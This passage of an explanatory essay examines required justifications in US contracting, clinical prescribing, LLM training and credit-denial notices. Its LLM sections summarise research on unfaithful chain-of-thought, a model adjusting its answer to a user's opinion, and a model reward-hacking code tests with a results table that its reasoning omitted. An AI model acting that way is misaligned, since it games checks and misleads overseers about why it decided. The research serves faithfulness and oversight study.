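Officials can also avoid having to give reasons by keeping a decision below the size that triggers the requirement. American agencies normally have to open contracts to competition or publicly justify not doing so. They did not need to justify uncompeted contracts under the 8(a) program, which supports small businesses owned by disadvantaged people and groups, until March 16, 2011, when a new rule required a justification for any uncompeted 8(a) contract worth more than $20 million.

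The justification is a rationale schema that has to describe what the agency needs, name the legal exception that allows it to skip competition, and explain why doing so serves the agency's interests and why the price is fair. A senior official has to approve the justification, and the agency has to publish it. The rules about when an agency may skip competition stayed the same, so Stiglitz could study the duty to explain separately.

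Stiglitz compared the change in large contracts with the change in smaller ones:

$$\text{effect} = (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}) - (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}})$$

Here $L$ is the share of contracts above $20 million that agencies opened to competition, and $S$ is the share for smaller contracts. Subtracting the change in $S$ removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally.

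The version published in 2025 reports that the duty substantially increased competition. In the 2021 working paper, Stiglitz put the increase at 25 to 35 percentage points, depending on which other factors the calculation included.

The working paper also compared contracts just above $20 million with those just below it and found an increase of about 50 points. This comparison is fair only if nobody chooses which side of the line a contract falls on. Stiglitz's tests in the working paper found little sign that the new duty had led people to do this. However, the published version reports that sophisticated organizations were doing this, so the 50-point estimate is unreliable.

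Stiglitz points out that sorting is itself evidence that the duty mattered, because people would hardly bother to avoid an empty formality. But sorting could also inflate the main estimate. Suppose an agency awards ten large contracts a year, six of them through competition, and then cuts the other four to $19.5 million each. All its remaining large contracts are competitive, so the rate rises from 60% to 100% without any extra competition. The working paper's estimates barely changed when Stiglitz left out contracts within $1 million of the threshold. Leaving those out would deal with the four contracts in this example, but not with a $30 million contract that an official split in half.

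A contract just under the threshold doesn't prove that anyone was avoiding the duty, though. *Federal Contracting* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, describes an Army Corps of Engineers office that usually capped certain uncompeted contracts at $15 million. After receiving a memo about the coming rule, the office misread $20 million as the maximum and awarded four contracts with ceilings of exactly that amount, so the threshold seems to have made the contracts bigger. The office's officials said they hadn't known they had to justify larger ones.

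#### The first justifications

Few officials followed the new rule at first. GAO examined the 14 uncompeted 8(a) contracts above $20 million that agencies awarded in roughly the first year, and found the required justification for only three. In five cases officials didn't know about the requirement, and in four they had prepared the wrong kind of justification. The Drug Enforcement Administration decided not to write one for a $448 million contract because it had started the process before the rule took effect. The Small Business Administration was not allowed to accept a large contract without a justification, but had no procedure for checking that one existed.

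These 14 contracts may give a misleading picture. Officials who knew about the duty could avoid it by holding a competition, so officials who didn't know would be overrepresented among those who still awarded uncompeted contracts. Compliance also improved, and the auditors later found that the Defense Department was properly justifying most of its uncompeted contracts, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon’s Sole-Source Contracts Continue to Dwindle, Says GAO* (2014).

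Some of the fall in uncompeted contracts may have come from direct orders. In January 2011, before the rule took effect, Army leaders told contracting officials to limit uncompeted 8(a) contracts over $20 million. That instruction applied only to large contracts, so subtracting the change in smaller ones would not remove its effect. Defense Department officials questioned for GAO's *DOD Small Business Contracting* (2016) overwhelmingly attributed the decline to a general push for competition. Officials at almost half of the offices also said that smaller budgets or needs had left most of their contracts below the threshold.

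At least some of the extra competition was real. The auditors looked at nine contracts that agencies had awarded without competition and since replaced, and more than half of the replacements were awarded competitively. In one case, the Army replaced a ten-year contract worth $397 million with a competitive four-year contract worth $140 million.

Evidence from after the duty was relaxed also gives some support to Stiglitz's conclusion. In March 2020, the Defense Department raised its threshold to $100 million. The figures in GAO's *DOD Small Business Contracting* (2022) imply that the department awarded 54 uncompeted 8(a) contracts over $22 million in the four and a half years before the change, and 105 in the year and a half after it. But the number had been growing since 2016, so the higher threshold can't explain the whole increase. None of the later contracts exceeded $100 million, but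 none of the earlier ones did either, so this isn't evidence that officials were trying to stay under the new limit.

#### Fewer contracts and different winners

The published study also reports that the duty reduced the number of contracts and changed which firms won them. In the working paper, the number of large contracts fell by about half relative to smaller ones. Stiglitz can't tell whether the lost contracts were favors that nobody could have defended or worthwhile projects that officials abandoned.

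The working paper also found that the share of contracts going to firms owned by Native American tribes and similar groups fell by about 35 percentage points, while the share going to firms based in or near Washington rose by 21. Washington firms may have had better access to lawyers who understood the new procedure. Tribal firms also had more to lose, because agencies could previously give them contracts of any size without competition or explanation.

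Stiglitz's data can't separate the effect of writing a justification from the effects of the approval and publication that came with it. The writing seems unlikely to have been the main deterrent. One justification that Stiglitz reproduces, for office space at Kennedy Airport, is about five pages long, and writing that much is probably less work than holding a competition for a $20 million contract. Officials may have worried more about asking a superior for approval, or about publishing a weak explanation where rival firms could read it.

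### Typed reasons in medicine

The best experimental evidence from everyday work comes from doctors, who sometimes prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics don't help. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized trial in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. In some of them, a doctor who ordered an antibiotic for such an infection saw a prompt to type a justification that would appear in the patient's record.

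Over 18 months, the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% with this prompt and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group. The prompt therefore accounts for about seven percentage points of the reduction, and the other eleven would probably have happened without it. Doctors in the control group may have become more careful partly because they knew researchers were tracking their prescriptions.

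The trial also tested a form of checking that required no explanation. Some doctors received regular emails comparing their prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. Their rate of unnecessary prescribing fell from 19.9% to 3.7%, about five percentage points more than the control group's. Knowing that their prescribing was being monitored therefore reduced doctors' unnecessary prescriptions nearly as much as having to type a reason.

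Writing a reason may have helped anyway, because the prompt made doctors stop and think while they could still cancel the order. But an interruption alone may not be enough. Another group saw a message suggesting other treatments but didn't have to justify anything, and the trial did not establish that this group improved more than the control group.

#### What the doctors typed

*A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (2022) provides evidence about the quality of such justifications from a different set of alerts. It examined 560 justifications from three pilot projects at clinics in Chicago. The alerts appeared when clinicians ordered opioids, risky medicines for older patients, or tests that older patients probably didn't need. Clinicians could cancel the order, type a reason that colleagues would see, or leave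 the box empty, in which case the record would state that they had given no justification.

The average justification was 29 characters long, slightly longer than "acute pain, short course". Some were a single word, such as "anxiety" or "discussed". Three doctors rated whether each one reflected sound clinical judgment and classified 65% as uncertain.

A decision with an uncertain rating may still have been right, because the raters saw only what the clinician had typed in the box, and the rest of the patient's record might have explained the decision. But a colleague who relied on the justification alone would have the same difficulty judging it. In about a third of cases, clinicians typed no reason, even though the omission would appear in the record.

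Clinicians could also avoid the alerts for tests by listing a relevant diagnosis, such as a history of prostate cancer, and the researchers expected them to learn this. If the diagnosis is correct, the patient's record becomes more complete. But a doctor who is tired of the alerts has a reason to enter a diagnosis that isn't quite right, and the record would then be worse than if nobody had asked her for an explanation.

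The antibiotic trial measured decisions, while the Chicago study rated explanations, so neither establishes how the two are related. Together they suggest that a requirement can change decisions even if the explanations people write are poor. This is possible because a doctor who reconsiders and cancels the order doesn't have to type anything. Like the bank's refusal forms, the justifications on file cover only decisions that went ahead, so they don't record how many orders doctors canceled.

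## What happens when a model is trained to explain itself in a set form

Asking for a format affects one response, but training changes the model's parameters, so its effects can persist when the prompt no longer mentions a format. Training can also change parts of the output that a request hardly affects. Lee and colleagues found that asking for JSON barely changed a model's thinking, but a developer can score the thinking itself during training.

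For the loan officer, this is the difference between being handed a form once and earning a bonus for every form she completes properly, over thousands of applications. She might learn to study the file in the order the form suggests, or she might learn only what a properly completed form looks like.

### What a format reward pays for

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A format reward is the part of the score that depends on the answer's form. In a simple version, the score is

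$$r = (1-\lambda)\,c + \lambda f$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, $f$ is 1 if it has the required format and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ is the weight on format. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, set $\lambda$ to 0.1, so a correct answer in the wrong format scores 0.9 and a wrong answer in the right format scores 0.1. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, published in July, simply add $c$ and $f$, which weights them equally. A wrong answer with the right tags then earns as much as a right answer without them.

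A format reward can have a large influence even when its weight is small. Both groups used training methods that rescale each answer's score by subtracting the average for all answers to the same problem and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose a model writes five answers to a hard problem, all of them wrong, and two have the right format. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. After rescaling, the two well-formatted answers get about +1.2 and the others about −0.8. These are the same values they would get if all five had the right format and those two were also correct. So on problems that the model can't yet solve, it learns only format from this reward. Once every answer has the right format, $f$ is the same for all of them and has no further effect.

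The format term usually checks only that the tags are in place. If a model refuses the roofer because of his debts but writes "limited credit experience" between the right tags, it still gets the full reward as long as refusing was correct. The correctness term does put some pressure on the reasoning, since training favours written steps that lead to right answers. But when the model can find the answer immediately, it gets the same reward whether the reason it writes is true or invented.

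### A reward for sticking to one language

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a case where rewarding form had a measurable drawback. Its developers first trained a model called R1-Zero to reason by reinforcement learning alone. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), they rewarded accuracy and the use of thinking tags, and did not use another neural network as a judge because the model might learn to exploit it. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its thinking was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese.

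For the final model, the developers started with thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking. They then added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the thinking that belonged to the target language. The reward slightly lowered performance, which they accepted so that people could read the thinking.

The drop in performance was small, but it suggests that training a model to follow a rule about form can affect its reasoning. Perhaps switching languages had helped the model with some steps. The new reward may also simply have competed with the reward for accuracy.

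### Searching from memory

*SSRL* provides evidence in the other direction, with a format closer to a rationale schema. Fan, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama models to answer factual questions from memory by imitating a web search. The model thinks, writes a search query, writes the search results itself, and then answers, putting each part in its own tags. Adding a reward for following this format improved accuracy on all six sets of questions. Without the reward, responses grew much longer and less coherent.

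The search format also did better than plain step-by-step reasoning when models were trained on each with reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% with the search format and 38.6% with the plain one, and the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 35.2% and 26.5%. Part of this gain may have come from another change in the search training, which excluded the text of the invented results when updating the model.

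These scores don't measure one drawback of the format. Its "information" field looks like the output of a search, but the model wrote it from memory. If a bank trained a model this way and called the field "credit record", the model might produce a convincing record without having looked one up. The label would then make every explanation misleading, even when the decision was right.

### Garbled text after the answer

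A loosely written format rule can cause problems in training. Tang and colleagues compared two rules on a model with 104 billion parameters. The loose one required tags only around the thinking. Under this rule, responses quickly became longer while the reward stayed flat. The researchers read the responses and found that the model was adding endless garbled text after its answer. The strict rule also required tags around the answer and made the response end there, which stopped the garbled text.

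The loose rule never rewarded garbled text, but it left a place where the model could add text without penalty. This stage of training also gave longer responses more weight, to encourage long reasoning.

The same thing may explain some of the gains in *SSRL*, where responses also grew uncontrollably long without a format reward. Fan, Zhang and colleagues capped responses at 4,096 tokens, so a model that kept writing could reach the limit before it answered. A format reward may therefore help partly by teaching the model to finish, which is useful but has little to do with better reasoning.

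Larger models may need less help structuring their reasoning. Tang and colleagues had to design a reward to make their 104-billion-parameter model organize its reasoning and check its work. Their trillion-parameter model started doing both without that reward, using numbered headings although the prompt only told it to reason step by step. It was still rewarded for using tags, so this doesn't show what it would have done with no format reward.

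On 90 competition problems, another language model judged the trillion-parameter model's reasoning easier to follow than that of four other models. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. Some of the model's messier passages were probably more candid. In one, the model couldn't make sense of a question, guessed what its author had intended, and wrote "I'll wing it and go with 2," which few people would expect to find in the "reason" field of a form.

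### Learning from someone who already knew the answer

Developers often have questions with good answers but no written reasoning. They can show a model both the question and the answer, ask it to write reasoning that connects them, and train a second model on that reasoning. The second model then learns from explanations written after the answer was known.

Peng, Chen and colleagues argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (February 2026) that this creates a mismatch, because the writer produces the reasoning from the question and the answer, while the student will have to produce it from the question alone. A writer who already knows the answer has little need to explore or turn back. The student may therefore learn a confident, direct style that fails when it doesn't know the answer.

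They measure how much the answer guides the writing with

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t}\Big[H(\,\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(\,\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\Big]$$

where $H$ is a model's uncertainty about the next token and $R_{<t}$ is the reasoning so far. The result is the average drop in uncertainty from seeing the answer, so a high value means that the answer strongly influenced the choice of words.

An obvious remedy is to tell the writer not to reveal the answer until the end. This slightly reduced how many words from the answer appeared in the reasoning, but it raised a rescaled version of the influence measure from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling people not to think of a white bear, which they can only obey by keeping the bear in mind. Reasoning that avoids stating the answer may also be vaguer, and so harder to predict for a reader who doesn't know the answer. That would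 raise the score even if the writer wasn't monitoring for the answer.

A fixed format worked better. The writer first produced a skeleton, a list of steps that each had one of eight labels, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and a short description without results, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The writer then used the skeleton to produce the full reasoning, and the measure of influence fell to 33.3. Because writers sometimes omitted labels or included results in the skeleton, Peng and colleagues also trained a writer for this task.

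The table shows how two student models then did on graduate-level science questions and on the 2025 AIME.

| Reasoning the student learned from | Qwen3 8B, science (%) | Qwen3 8B, AIME (%) | Qwen3 32B, science (%) | Qwen3 32B, AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 58.1 | 70.0 | 64.1 | 73.3 |
| Written with the answer in view | 49.5 | 33.3 | 60.6 | 56.7 |
| As above, with strong instructions to hide the answer | 51.2 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 49.2 |
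| Written from a skeleton | 53.2 | 40.0 | 62.7 | 56.7 |
| Written from a skeleton by a trained writer | 56.6 | 44.2 | 65.2 | 59.2 |

The smaller model lost more than half its accuracy on the AIME after being trained on ordinary answer-first reasoning. Peng and colleagues think such reasoning teaches harmful habits, but they also say the training data had little mathematics at this level. Training on the same questions might have lowered the scores no matter who wrote the reasoning. The AIME also has only 30 problems a year, so the trained writer's advantage over ordinary answer-first reasoning is about three problems for the smaller model.

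A smaller experiment allows a better comparison because it included students trained on reasoning written without access to the answer. They scored 45.2 on a set of open-ended requests, while students trained on ordinary answer-first reasoning scored 44.0. With a different teacher model, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. Writing the reasoning with the answer already known seems to have lowered scores by only one or two points on these tasks. Reasoning from the trained skeleton writer raised the scores to 55.1 and 44.0, though some of that gain may come from the writer's extra training.

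#### A model trained to reason post hoc

Those scores measure how well the students answer questions, so they don't show whether the students learned to choose an answer first and explain it later. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model to explain answers it already had. They used three kinds of puzzle, including counting the business days between two dates. A small model solved fewer than 20% of these puzzles without written reasoning and more than 90% with it.

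One model learned to produce 5,000 correct solutions for each kind of puzzle from prompts that gave the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning. A comparison model learned to produce the same solutions from prompts that didn't include the answer, so only the comparison model needed the reasoning to find it.

To detect the difference, the researchers compared the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning, $p_{\text{with}}$, with the probability of the same answer when they told it not to reason, $p_{\text{without}}$:

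$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\log p_{\text{with}} - \log p_{\text{without}}}{-(\log p_{\text{with}} + \log p_{\text{without}})}$$

Necessity is about 0.91 if the probability is 0.9 with reasoning and 0.1 without it, and zero if the probability is 0.9 in both cases. In the model trained to reason post hoc, necessity fell relative to the baseline during training, so the measure worked as intended.

However, the prompt still contained the answer during this test, so the model could copy it. The experiment is good evidence for the measure, but it doesn't show that training on answer-first explanations makes a model decide first when it hasn't been given the answer. Testing that would require giving the trained model new puzzles without the answers.

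The researchers also trained a model to fill its thinking with reasoning about an unrelated puzzle. The model could still solve the real puzzle, although they found it difficult to keep accuracy high. Its correct answers would have earned the full score under a format reward that checked only the tags.

### Rewarding explanations that predict other answers

If checking the form isn't enough, a developer can reward explanations for being informative about the decision. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward explanations that let a reader predict what the model would have answered to a slightly different question. The main version works as follows:

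1. Take a multiple-choice question and add a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. The question without the cue is the altered version.
2. Have the model answer both versions with written reasoning.
3. Show a second model the question with the cue, the first model's reasoning and its answer, and ask it to predict the answer to the version without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
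4. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning to say openly that the cue influenced it. Try up to ten times, until the second model predicts correctly.
5. Train the first model to make the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely, then repeat the process.

One question was whether it was wrong for a woman to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving. The user added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion, wrote that eating the donut was a minor matter and answered no, but it didn't say the opinion had influenced it. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge this unacceptable, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and again answered no.

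The training made the explanation more truthful without changing the decision. Hase and Potts intended this, since their reward does not depend on whether a model should rely on the cue. A bank could use the method to learn that its model refused the roofer because a manager's note had suggested it, but the model would still refuse the roofer.

On logic questions, the second model caught 87% of cue-driven answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. A score that combines catches and false alarms rose by 31 to 48 points across four sets of questions. Just asking for faithful reasoning helped much less. Even with the best of several prompts, which described the test to the model, Qwen3 235B was 25 points behind the trained version.

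The rewritten explanations are post hoc, because the model writes them after producing both answers. They can still be faithful, because comparing the answers has shown what made them differ. Peng and colleagues' writers knew only the answer, but here the model also has evidence about what caused it.

Rewriting was also faster than reinforcement learning alone, in which the model finds good explanations by trial and error. It reached a combined score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten. Rewriting also did better on kinds of cue that the model hadn't seen in training (81% compared with about 67%), and it didn't make the reasoning longer.

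The gains were much smaller outside this setting. When another model invented the altered questions, for example by replacing "most" with "least", prediction improved by only about two points. On two of the question sets, even that gain came from more consistent answers, not better explanations. Training on either cues or invented questions didn't help with the other. The method also barely helped with cues against an answer, raising the combined score from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of one.

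Accuracy usually fell by one or two points. Hase and Potts suspect that adding a reward for correct answers would prevent this. A harder problem for a bank is knowing which influences to test. To catch a bias against seasonal workers, it would need pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's job.

### Hiding the question from the answer

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) takes a more forceful approach by preventing the model from looking directly at the question while it writes its answer. It's as if one loan officer read the roofer's file and made notes, and a second officer had to decide from the notes.

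First, they train the model on four kinds of example:

- an ordinary question with its reasoning and answer
- the same question with reasoning that leads to a different answer, followed by that answer
- the question with a misleading cue added, followed by the original reasoning and answer
- a blank in place of the question, followed by the original reasoning and answer

In the last three kinds, the model learns only from the answer. This teaches it to follow whatever reasoning it is given without teaching it to write false reasoning. When the trained model is in use, a mask sets the attention from the answer's tokens to the question's tokens to zero. The multiple-choice options stay visible so that the model can choose one.

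Wang and colleagues tested three models on four sets of questions. In all twelve combinations, CASE had a higher combined faithfulness score than any competing method, by 37% on average. Accuracy averaged 74.9% with CASE, compared with 70.3% for the original models, so CASE did not appear to reduce accuracy. The increase in accuracy doesn't show that faithful reasoning is more accurate, because training also gave all the models practice on the same kinds of question, and competing methods often raised accuracy as much.

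The mask did most of the work, as these results for Llama 3.1 8B on easy science questions show.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Answers changed when dots replaced the reasoning (%) | Answers changed when a different question replaced the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2 | 4.2 | 35.8 |
| Training only | 94.6 | 7.8 | 23.0 |
| Mask only | 93.4 | 61.0 | 1.8 |
| Training and mask | 94.4 | 63.6 | 0.2 |

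These figures are less impressive than they look, because the mask almost guarantees them. When the mask hides the question and dots replace the reasoning, the model has little to use except the answer options. Swapping the question can't change the answer much if the model can't use the question directly when it answers. The tests confirm that the mask works, but they don't show that the model has become more likely to rely on its reasoning. Good results on question sets that the model hadn't trained on are also unsurprising, since the mask applies to any question.

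On yes-or-no questions, the mask has to leave the statement that the model is judging visible. Swapping the question on these items changed more answers with CASE than in the original models (48.0% compared with 38.2% for Llama, and 36.6% compared with 19.8% for Qwen3 8B). The models trained with CASE could evidently still answer directly from the question, without relying on the explanation.

Information can also get around the mask. The model can access the question while it writes the reasoning, so its activations at each word can carry details that aren't in the text, and the answer can draw on those activations. If the model decided to refuse the roofer as soon as it processed his occupation, the activations could carry that decision to the answer without it appearing in the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues count this as information passing through the reasoning, but a manager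 who can read only the words wouldn't see it. They also tried deleting the question and generating the answer from the text of the reasoning alone, which would close this route, but both accuracy and faithfulness were worse than with the mask.

Teaching a model to follow its reasoning to whatever conclusion it supports involves a further trade-off. If the notes on the roofer's file add up his debts wrongly, a model that must rely on the notes will probably repeat the mistake, while one that could still see the file might detect it.

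#### Changing how the model learns

Jia and colleagues change how the model learns from the reward without changing the reward itself. In their most consistent method, only the positions of the reasoning tokens contribute directly to parameter updates. They tried it on code repair, rewarding a Gemma 3 model for passing tests it could see. With or without the new method, the model learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected results. It passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones.

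After ordinary training, the model almost never mentioned the table in its reasoning. With the new method, it mentioned the table far more often but still cheated. The method did not reduce accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems. When the researchers later added misleading hints to those problems, the model followed them about as often as after ordinary training, but the hinted value still appeared in its reasoning about 90% of the time. As with the donut, the influence on the answer became easier to see but did not go away.

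### Training on reasons

Training on reasons may also change decisions in situations that the training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models. In one, researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to almost nothing, even though advising someone else is a rather different task. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explains how the model should act and why.

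Training on cases that resembled the test was less useful because it improved the model's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. This is roughly what one would expect if the other training taught the model considerations it could apply elsewhere, while practice on similar cases taught it which response to give. But the training sets also differed in subject and style, so the reasons may not have caused the whole difference.

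Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, is less encouraging about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey says that it "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that one kind of training carried over and another didn't, because Lindsey doesn't say that training always generalizes poorly.

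Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Lindsey tested a fixed schema. Kutasov and colleagues studied what the model learned from, but didn't compare the same reasons written in free text and in set fields. Lindsey's warning doesn't distinguish training with a form from training without one. If a bank trained a model on thousands of completed refusal forms, the model might learn to weigh debts against seasonal earnings more carefully wherever the question comes up, or only when it sees the form.

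To tell these apart, the bank could train three copies of a model on the same loan decisions. The first copy's training data would contain only the verdicts, the second's would add the reasons in ordinary prose, and the third's would put those same reasons in the fields of the form. The bank would then test all three copies on new applications, some without the form, and compare their decisions. It would also have to change one fact at a time in those applications to check whether the reasons each copy gave had actually affected its decisions.

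## What happens when the law prescribes the reasons for automated decisions

The bank settles how its scoring model works before the roofer applies, so the model gives him the same score whether or not the bank sends him an explanation afterwards. A legal duty to explain can therefore change who gets a loan only by affecting the bank's earlier choice of the model and the information that goes into it. American credit law has the longest record on this. Congress made lenders explain refusals in the 1970s, and lenders have relied on scoring systems for much of the time since.

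### What a refusal notice must contain

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender that refuses an applicant can either state its specific reasons immediately or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to request them, in which case it must supply them within 30 days of the request. It must give the principal reasons. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or to cite the lender's internal standards, since either explanation would apply to almost anyone the lender refused.

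The official commentary on the rule, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation must be faithful, not merely plausible. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what his car has to do with repaying a loan.

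The factors the lender may cite depend on how it reached the decision. If a scoring system refused the roofer, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If he passed that stage and the loan officer then turned him down, they must come from what she reviewed. If his score was borderline and she refused him after a closer look, the reasons must come from both sets of factors. If a system automatically refuses applicants because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, the lender must name that fact.

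A lender that used a credit score also has to list up to four factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. But that list doesn't satisfy Regulation B, because it explains only the score, which might have played a small part in the lender's decision to refuse credit.

The regulation sets no number of reasons, though the CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The CFPB's sample letter for scoring systems lists four: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience and number of recent inquiries.

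Lenders may write their own forms, but using the sample forms properly is enough to comply. This gives lenders a mild incentive to build their models from the kinds of factors already listed on those forms.

### How lenders compute reason codes

A traditional scoring system awards points for each factor and adds them up. To choose the reason codes, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for some group of applicants, and ranks the shortfalls:

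$$d_j = m_j - x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the applicant's points on factor $j$ and $m_j$ is the group's average. Suppose the bank scores the roofer on type of occupation (A), existing debts (B) and credit history (C).

| Factor | Roofer's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: occupation | 20 | 40 | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| B: debts | 15 | 30 | 15 | 36 | 21 |
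| C: credit history | 12 | 25 | 13 | 30 | 18 |
| Total | 47 | 95 | 48 | 98 | 51 |

The bank's reasons for refusing the applicant, in order, are A, B, C when he is compared with applicants near the pass mark, but B, C, A when he is compared with all applicants. His total is 47 and the bank refuses him in both cases.

Both rankings are lawful. The commentary describes one method that uses applicants whose total was "at or slightly above" the minimum passing score, and another that uses all applicants. It also allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to either.

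If the bank gives two reasons, the roofer learns under the first method that his occupation and debts counted against him, and under the second that his debts and credit history did. The commentary doesn't allow a lender to omit a principal reason, but the lender's choice of method determines which reasons are principal. A bank that doesn't want to tell roofers that their occupation lowers their scores could use the second method and give only two reasons.

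Both lists are true because they explain different things. The shortfalls under the first method add up to 48 points, roughly what the roofer needed to pass, so that method explains the refusal more directly. The second explains why he scored below the average applicant. The sample letter describes its list as the reasons the person did not score well "compared with other applicants", which would leave him unsure which comparison the bank had made.

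He also couldn't rely on either list as advice. If he raised his points for occupation and debts to the average for people who narrowly passed, he would have 40 + 30 + 12 = 82 points and the bank would still refuse him.

#### Models that don't add up points

Many newer models don't give separate points for each factor. Suppose a model refuses people only if they have both irregular income and large debts. The roofer has both, and would get the loan if either were different. A tool called SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides the credit for a result among the factors. It averages the difference each one makes over every order in which they could be added. Let $v$ be 1 if the model would refuse an otherwise ordinary applicant who has the listed features, and 0 if it would approve him. The share for irregular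 income is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{income}) - v(\text{neither})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{debts})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The other half goes to debts. The roofer needs to fix only one of the two problems, and this seemingly fair split hides that.

Somebody using the tool still has to choose the comparison group that defines the "otherwise ordinary applicant". For a system that simply adds points, SHAP in its usual form reproduces the shortfalls in the table, in one order or the other depending on the group. The commentary is written for systems that score each factor, and gives no test for whether a method for another kind of model is similar enough.

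### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB tried to settle some of these questions in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered lenders that use complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms. When it issued the first, the CFPB (2022) said that lenders had to give specific reasons even if they relied on such algorithms. Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, concluded that using a model too complex to explain might itself break the law.

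Neither circular still stands. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the many documents that the agency withdrew on May 12, 2025.

The regulation and its commentary remain, however, and contain no exception for complex models. A lender that doesn't know which factors its model relied on can't accurately describe them, so Cooley's conclusion seems to hold even without the circular. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, responded to the withdrawals with a paper on the guidance's "continued vitality". Lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the agency interprets the rule, and they may be less afraid that it will enforce that interpretation.

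### Does the duty change the model?

A bank can meet its legal duty to give reasons for its loan decisions by choosing a model that is easy to explain, or by keeping a complex model and adding a tool such as SHAP to produce the notices. The added tool does not affect who gets a loan.

One way to make a model easier to explain is to make it monotonic, which means that increasing a given factor can move the score in only one direction. Without this constraint, a model might learn that people with moderate debts repay more reliably than people with none, perhaps because they have had practice. Someone could then lose points for having no debts, and an applicant told that his debts were a problem might lower his score by paying them off. In a monotonic model, more debt can never raise the score. The notices make more sense, but the model can't use the pattern even if it is real, so some applicants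 will get a different decision.

The American credit bureau Equifax constrained NeuroDecision, its neural network for credit scoring, to be monotonic so that it could supply reason codes. This is fairly direct evidence that the duty to give reasons has influenced the design of at least one commercial model, but it doesn't show how often lenders make the same choice or how many applicants it affects. Lenders may also want monotonic models because the constraint makes a model less likely to learn accidental patterns from its data.

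The duty could also change a model by making some factors embarrassing to disclose. If the bank has to write "type of occupation" to every roofer it refuses, it may drop the factor to avoid complaints. The model would then change even if the notices stayed as terse as the doctors' typed justifications. But dropping the factor might not help the roofer much if the model still scores him on how his income varies from month to month, which could reveal much the same information.

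These effects are hard to measure because the duty covers nearly all consumer lending, which leaves few lenders to compare. Business loans may offer a way around this. A business with revenue of $1 million or less has nearly the same right to reasons as a consumer, while a larger one gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing. Researchers could compare how lenders treat firms on either side of that threshold, much as Stiglitz compared contracts on either side of $20 million. They would probably underestimate the effect, because the CFPB lets lenders treat all businesses alike, and those that do have no reason to use different models for the two groups.

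#### The cost of insisting on simple models

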